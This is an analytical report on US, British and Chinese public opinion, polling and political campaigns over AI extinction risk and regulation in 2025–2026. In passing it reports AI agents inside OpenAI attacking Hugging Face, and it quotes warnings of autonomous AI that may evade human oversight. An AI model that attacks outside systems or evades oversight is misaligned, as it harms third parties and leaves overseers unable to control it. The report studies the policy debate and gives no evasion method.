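People who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This worry is about who writes the rules, so it can support a tougher law than the companies asked for. Many Americans would be receptive to this objection. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the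 leaders of AI companies.

A related charge is that the warnings work as advertising, because they make AI seem powerful and therefore worth buying. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 for attention to real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi's results give the charge a little support, because headlines about extinction made readers see AI as more powerful, but they did not measure whether readers also became more willing to buy it. A sales motive doesn't explain the warnings of people with nothing to sell, such as the academic Yoshua Bengio, or of researchers who resign.

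### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods advance faster than they are turned into products, and that people and organisations adopt those products more slowly still. They give the example of electricity, which factories took about forty years to gain much from because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to be just as slow to trust AI with important decisions, which would give societies decades to correct mistakes. They want governments to build resilience, such as by improving cyber defences. They think restricting who may develop powerful AI would add to the danger by concentrating the technology in a few hands.

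But a laboratory that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for a hospital to adopt it. By Anthropic's count, AI already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, so no customer's caution could have delayed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for jobs and economic growth than for loss of control. They could reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run. Toby Ord makes a similar point about how fast each generation of AI can follow the last.

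*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises two well-known warnings of 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both arguments depend on three steps. An intelligence explosion occurs, it leads to superintelligence, and the superintelligence's goals turn out to be lethally wrong. All three steps together are less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give all three a 51% chance. At 50% per step, the result is 12.5%. Doubts about the steps are a good reason to reject near-certainty, but they leave a risk that most people would want to reduce.

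### Does caution hand the lead to a rival?

Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and Sacks have argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The argument is strongest against a halt to AI development by the United States alone, because Chinese laboratories could still build the dangerous systems and Americans would have less influence over how they were built.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that this way of thinking weakens the international agreement that would solve the problem, because every major power worries that binding limits might restrain it more than its rival. The paper also describes Chinese regulation as permissive for the same competitive reason, so each country can cite the other's lax rules to justify its own.

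American voters mostly reject the argument when pollsters present it. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, as a majority had in March 2025. Voters also wanted to keep that lead, so the argument appeals to something they value. The result was closer in a Public First poll for Politico on 13–15 September. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to lead.

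### What changes people's minds in tests?

Supporters of AI safety have tested their own messages more thoroughly than anyone seems to have tested the counter-messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and wanted to know which messages would bring people into a campaign, not which ones people believe.

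A real incident may overcome the last of those obstacles. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions held in July and August 2026, in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to scripts. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script instead told the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and catastrophic risks stopped sounding like fearmongering to them. But the story may not explain all of the change, because the firm also revised other parts of the script. For instance, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to measure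 the size of an effect.

The same groups heard a techno-optimist script, and most did not believe its promises about health, food and economic growth. This is weak evidence that counter-messages fail, because the script promised benefits without rebutting the danger. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it may not have written the strongest case against them.

Optimistic messages did change opinion in an experiment on a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about that effect. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A campaign against existential warnings might therefore do better by praising AI than by arguing about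 extinction, although the experiment didn't test positive messages on people who had just read such warnings.

A Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the talk from that of the conversation.

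A better test would randomly assign people to read a warning, a rebuttal, both or neither, and then ask whether they support a particular law. Comparing those who read both with those who read only the warning would show what the rebuttal adds. If a share *p* of people support the law and the researchers want a good chance of detecting a change of *d*, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^{2}}$$

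people. With support near 50% and a change of five percentage points, that means 1,600 per group, or 6,400 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that.

### Did opinion change in September 2026?

Extinction warnings and Trump's claim that they were a hoax both received heavy news coverage in September 2026. Only a poll that repeats an earlier question can show whether they changed opinion, and Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, 53% did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

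The big change on this question therefore came before the autumn. The warnings and the replies may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have affected what people expect from AI in daily life. Those expectations are a poor measure of whether people fear extinction. Gallup (2026) found a similar souring, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good rising from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, back to about its 2023 level.

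Americans' concern about extinction has split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Trump and Sacks may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, or liberals may have become more worried because they distrust an administration close to the industry. Two polls three years apart aren't enough to tell which explanation is right or what happened in September.

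In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of adults in Britain were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The following autumn's warnings therefore had more room to make worried people more worried than to increase their number. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a further rise in concern after the September warnings.

### Why do polls on extinction disagree?

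In American polls taken within a single year, the share of people who fear that AI could end humanity ranged from 27% to 78%. The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and the highest from Public First. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a third figure, from a Yahoo News survey by YouGov.

| Date | What respondents said | Share | Source |
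|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| March 2026 | They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument |
| September 2026 | There is at least some risk that AI will destroy humanity | 78% | Sputnik |
| September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

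Much of the difference between the three figures on AI destroying humanity comes from the polls asking different questions, so the figures don't show that belief in extinction halved in eight months and then almost tripled in three. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would agree that there is some risk but not that extinction is likely. The 78% includes 15% who called the risk small, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds thought it at least moderate. Being concerned about extinction differs from thinking it likely, because a person can reasonably worry about something improbable if it would be terrible. Pollsters also sampled different groups, such as all adults or only registered voters.

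The answers a poll offers matter as much. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% do. Quinnipiac's question about daily life has no such option, so its figure for harm is higher. Public First found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an answer in the same month, 47% chose it and only 30% wanted to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt.

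Some survey questions don't separate extinction from other fears. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, asks whether AI is "an opportunity or a risk to human society". Someone who fears losing a job could give the same answer as someone who fears human extinction.

### Belief, priority and support for a law

People can believe that AI may kill everyone without treating it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. Someone worried about rent and medical bills may have no room for AI on a list of two, but politicians compete over the issues that voters do list.

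Opponents of extinction warnings are often concerned about priorities too. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of opponents gave, was that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up especially often. Arguments that superintelligence is impossible would do little to change these people's minds.

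Support for regulation is much broader than belief in extinction, but it depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence could accurately cite the first result, and a minister who opposes one the second. Voters also preferred required government review of the most capable models to the voluntary review Trump had chosen that month, by 65% to 22%.

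Some of the highest figures come from questions that mention no drawbacks. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but respondents weren't told what it would cost or how it would work. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for independent safety standards, which is more impressive because respondents were told the standards might slow development.

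Democrats and Republicans also seem to differ more over how serious AI's risks are than over whether to regulate it. In June, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious on 18–21 September. The June survey came before the September argument, which may have widened the gap on regulation too. But participants in the July focus groups supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, a campaign could persuade most people that the extinction risk is a hoax and a majority could still support safety rules.

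### How long do effects last, and do officials respond in the same way?

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey that showed people the headlines, and the Harvard survey compared answers immediately before and after one event. Neither shows whether a change in opinion lasts through a week of other news. A bill usually takes months to pass, and voters hear many opposing messages in that time. Researchers could find out by questioning the same people again a month later, which would cost more because some would drop out.

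Less is known about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that 64% of local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 agreed that government should regulate AI, and 72% favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The survey did not test whether alarm among their constituents would change these opinions. National politicians also hear from company lobbyists, intelligence agencies and party leaders, so a message that fails with the public may succeed with them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine what happens. As long as only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, Sacks may need to persuade only the president and a few dozen members of Congress.

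## Have public campaigns and counter-campaigns changed policy?

Campaigners have changed which bills legislators debate and some of what American state laws require. There is less evidence that they have changed any national government's policy. The governments in Washington, London and Beijing received the same warnings in September 2026 and reacted differently. The British prime minister later came closest to the campaigners' view, but he credited his own officials and the heads of AI companies.

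### What would show an effect

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If officials took a decision, or must have prepared it, before a campaign began, the campaign cannot have caused it. A decision that follows a campaign may still have another cause.

Officials' stated reasons are more direct evidence of influence, but politicians prefer to cite respectable sources, such as a government institute rather than a pressure group. Shared wording is stronger evidence. If a statute contains a clause that campaigners drafted, they probably influenced it, unless other people were already using the same words. Comparing places that heard the same message also helps, because if only one government acts, something particular to that place must explain the difference.

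Several causes other than campaigns could explain the policy changes. In 2026 AI systems caused a series of incidents, and criminals used AI in cyber-attacks. Elections and changes of leader brought new people to power. Companies also lobbied in private, which leaves few traces.

These rival explanations matter because evidence suggests a campaign was at work only if that evidence would have been less likely without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government that has just suffered a serious cyber-attack would tighten its AI rules 60% of the time without a campaign and 70% of the time with one. Seeing tighter rules should then raise the odds that a campaign was at work by only a sixth.

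### California and New York

Campaigners worried about extreme risks helped to write California's Senate Bill 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut the models down, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress.

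Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and so might give the public a false sense of security. The companies had mainly complained that it would slow innovation and drive developers out of the state. Newsom's stated reason therefore doesn't show that the companies persuaded him, but he would have had good reason not to mention it if they had.

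On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help develop better rules. They reported in June 2025, and within weeks the vetoed bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

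| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 3 days | 15 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

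Both sides influenced this legislation. Two states enacted the campaigners' ideas about safety plans and incident reports, but both reduced the fines to amounts that a large AI company would hardly notice and dropped the provisions that could have kept a model off the market. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the remaining duties added little to what they did, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

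The campaign for SB 1047 lost that bill to Newsom's veto but probably helped to set the terms of two later laws. Without the bill, Newsom would have had less reason to convene the experts whose report shaped California's SB 53, and New York's law then borrowed from California's.

### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state rules can also ask the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the measure.

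That vote saved the bills in California and New York, but it is little evidence that fear of extinction changed policy. The coalition against the measure would probably have won without the campaigners on extreme risk, since it also included state attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the measure, argued that Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections.

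Supporters of an override tried again that autumn, through the annual defence act, and failed. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

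In a draft of the order that leaked in November, officials attacked SB 53 by name as a law built on speculation about catastrophic risk. David Sacks was spreading a similar counter-message in public, but he was then Trump's AI adviser, so the similarity may only show that he helped write the draft. The final order left the passage out and instead criticised a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

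### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

After the override failed in Congress, some of the industry's investors tried to change who was elected there through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

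The money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

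The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Sledge estimates that they spent $21.3 million on his race, about 42% of their primary spending. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's total.

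Bores lost. Leading the Future had removed a lawmaker who pushed for state AI rules, and other legislators may have taken that as a warning. But Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost, so money alone can't explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which meant voters chose between candidates with similar views on the subject and did not send an opponent of regulation to Congress.

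Leading the Future then became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Most of what Leading the Future spent that autumn went to safe seats, where a committee can collect victories without changing anything. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this works with Fairshake, a similar network that the cryptocurrency industry funds. A spokesman announced a success rate of about 92%. White counted 74 wins out of 74 where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, and 10 out of 18 where the race was competitive. If its money had made no difference at all and each competitive race had been a coin toss, Fairshake could have expected

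$$\frac{74 + 9}{92} \approx 90\%$$

so the advertised rate is almost exactly what a network with no influence would achieve.

The few contested races offer a better test, and the candidate who received the most industry money in them lost. Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign and defeated her.

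Results on the other side were mixed. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through a Republican primary, but he lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. The simplest explanation is that voters turned against Republicans in general, since Democrats won control of Congress.

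Some of that hostility did concern AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of accelerating AI, but this means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Newsweek also found that the two parties' lawmakers differed clearly on data centres but hardly at all on AI safety or regulation.

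People who vote against data centres are usually concerned about electricity bills, water or noise. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger at data centres and at AI systems that might take people's jobs "and maybe kill us all". A new Congress hostile to data centres may pass rules on power supplies without addressing loss of control over AI.

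The policy effects won't be visible until the new Congress meets in January 2027. So far the counter-campaign has not obtained the national override it wanted. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it started with, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The warnings of 2026

While investors paid for election advertisements, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*. They wanted governments to be able to slow this development if needed, which Parekh compares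 to building a brake pedal, but they did not ask for an immediate stop.

Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Parekh writes that Coxon had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest, but left because he had concluded that no company could build self-improving AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

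Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, then said that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that the company was "trying its best". His figure is a personal judgment, but it was unusual for a current employee of an AI company to give such an estimate.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for slower development. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei set out the law he wanted:

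- Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, a company could keep improving its models but could not immediately use each new model to design its successor. The delay would give evaluators time to determine whether the model is safe enough for that work. Companies could also keep selling their existing models, which would benefit Amodei's own company as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

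Pachocki's essay on the dangers of AI, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's call all came within a single week, so nobody can measure the effect of each. These warnings cannot have produced the bills to ban superintelligence, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar filed theirs in the United States about a week before Coxon resigned, and Alex Sobel had to book his slot in the House of Commons in advance.

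### One message, three governments

The warnings were the same everywhere, which makes September 2026 a rough natural experiment. If the warnings alone were enough to persuade governments, all three should have moved towards them.

| Government | Position in July | First response in September | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Trump was considering controls on AI | Trump called the danger a hoax | Undefined "minimum guardrails" discussed with China |
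| London | Tests that companies could refuse; no AI bill | Ministers refused a ban | Four proposed guardrails; a Cabinet committee |
| Beijing | Xi wanted measures against loss of control | The Foreign Ministry criticised "fearmongering" | Promise of faster AI legislation |

None of the three governments adopted Amodei's plan, and none had placed a new legal duty on frontier developers by early December. Three months is a short time to pass a law, so this is better evidence of the governments' willingness to act than of what they may eventually do.

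The warnings may have backfired in Washington. Trump sounded open to controls in July, after an AI incident, but became hostile once the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown. He may have disliked the messengers, or the idea of slowing down during a race with China. Alternatively, his July remark may have meant little, since he had opposed most AI regulation from his first day back in office.

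The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered Amodei directly. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that fearmongering and confrontation "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Two days after Amodei's essay, China's standards committee published the third version of its safety framework, with passages on self-improving AI and human survival. The timing is weak evidence that the American warnings influenced the framework, because the committee publishes a new version every September and could hardly have written and agreed on a long technical document in two days. China's policy was moving in this direction before Coxon resigned, as Xi's July speech shows, and its officials mostly drew on incidents that had already happened.

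The comparison is limited because the United States and China each suspect that a slowdown would help the other, while Britain has no comparable lead to lose. Britain also has a large institute that can check the warnings against its own tests. The events of September therefore show that the message was not enough by itself to change policy. They leave open whether it matters in a country with a receptive government, a question best studied in Britain.

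### Why did the British prime minister change his tone?

Ministers refused to support Sobel's ban in September, when public alarm was at its height. In late November, more than two months after the September headlines, Andy Burnham warned that people could lose control of AI. If public pressure had been the main cause, the change should have come earlier. The new developments in November were a letter from the AI Security Institute, conversations with two company heads and a cyber-attack on a government department.

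Burnham's stated reasons fit that order of events. The Prime Minister's Office attributed his view to recent talks with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, and did not mention campaigners or the MPs who wanted a ban. The Straits Times reports that he also told MPs there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI the week before. Burnham would have had plenty of reasons to speak even if he had never heard of Coxon.

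The security services had also raised the subject independently of campaigners. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate quotes the remark.

The wording of Burnham's appeal doesn't indicate a single source either. He called for people always to retain control over AI. Xi had used a very similar phrase in July, and the leaders of Finland and Norway had published another in September. Burnham's guardrails on openness and independent checks resemble parts of Amodei's plan, but they leave out the power to block training and the compulsory wait, as well as the ban that British campaigners wanted.

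Even so, campaigning seems to have had some effect. Amodei, who had publicly called for a slowdown in September, also briefed Burnham in private and was among the AI laboratory leaders the prime minister cited. Burnham seems to have accepted Amodei's account of the danger but not the slowdown he proposed.

Legislators who wanted a ban can also claim a small success. The letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent in September also asked for an international agreement through the G20. Before the end of the month, Burnham had promised to put AI "centre stage" there, which Breese links to growing pressure for legislation. Any British prime minister might have chosen AI as a theme that year, so the timing only suggests that the letter had an effect. The change in Parliament's agenda was clearer. Koopman (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that within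 about a week of Coxon's resignation, Parliament had invited him to give evidence.

Public campaigns may also have influenced policy indirectly, and much earlier. Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, in the months when researchers and executives were first warning of extinction in open letters. If those warnings helped to create it, the campaigners of 2023 contributed to the letter that moved Burnham three years later. The evidence for that link is better than for most, because Sunak announced his AI summit soon after discussing existential threats with the company heads. But the company heads had private access to Sunak while the public campaigning was under way, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two.

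### ControlAI's record in Parliament

ControlAI, the group that published the September letter, has run the most systematic campaign in Britain. Its staff brief politicians one at a time. They write to a legislator they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction and then ask the legislator to sign a public statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the first months of this work, when two staff members usually led each briefing. Just over a third of those she met were MPs, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

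The group designed its statement to be easy to accept. It praises specialised AI for helping science and public services, says that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and calls for the binding regulation the government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party's manifesto. Supporters who want to go further can introduce a bill written by ControlAI. Sobel used the same language of security and sovereignty in the Commons. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

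*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest assessment. The post discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. It reports that about three full-time advisers, starting with no contacts in December 2024, held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures by May 2026. Nearly half the politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. Members of the public also sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails.

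The post concludes that this is among the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. It looks slower if one counts only MPs. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, which have little say over AI regulation, and the rest were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The campaign therefore recruited about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership and one of the post's eight comparisons, recruited 87 MPs in about a year. But it had wealthy backers and a cause that many MPs already supported, while ControlAI was explaining an idea that most MPs had never considered.

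Signatures are also only a means of getting legislation. Friends of the Earth launched its campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and the government announced a bill eighteen months later. ControlAI has campaigned for two years without getting the binding rules its statement asks for. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign at the end of July, so the total had apparently grown little since May. The September letter attracted fewer signatures from Westminster than the milder statement had, although it came during the week of the loudest warnings. The campaigners may have had little time to collect signatures, or a ban may have been harder to support than a promise the government had already made.

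The clearest example of ControlAI's influence on a legal text is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Sobel and other MPs proposed in March 2026. Sobel drafted it with the group's help. In an AI emergency, it would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down if there was a reasonable likelihood of serious damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

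Seven months later, ministers were considering whether to strengthen the same bill against loss of control. They may have taken the idea from Sobel's amendment, but they had in mind reports of near misses rather than shutdown orders, and several incidents had happened since the amendment. Downing Street mentioned neither measure when it described the bill on 30 November. The campaigners' proposal was well timed, but the government did not adopt it.

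ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office. According to the forum post, it had done so by early May 2026, at least two months before Burnham took office. The notes may have been kept after the change of prime minister, and some of the officials stayed on, but that briefing is weak evidence of influence on Burnham himself.

Companies had far better access to ministers. According to the same post, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Many of those meetings must have concerned data centres, public contracts or copyright, so the total doesn't measure lobbying against safety rules. The difference in access still helps explain why backbenchers came to support a ban while the government did not. The British bill to ban superintelligence, which ministers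 rejected, would probably not have existed without ControlAI, but the institute would still have tested the models and written to the prime minister.
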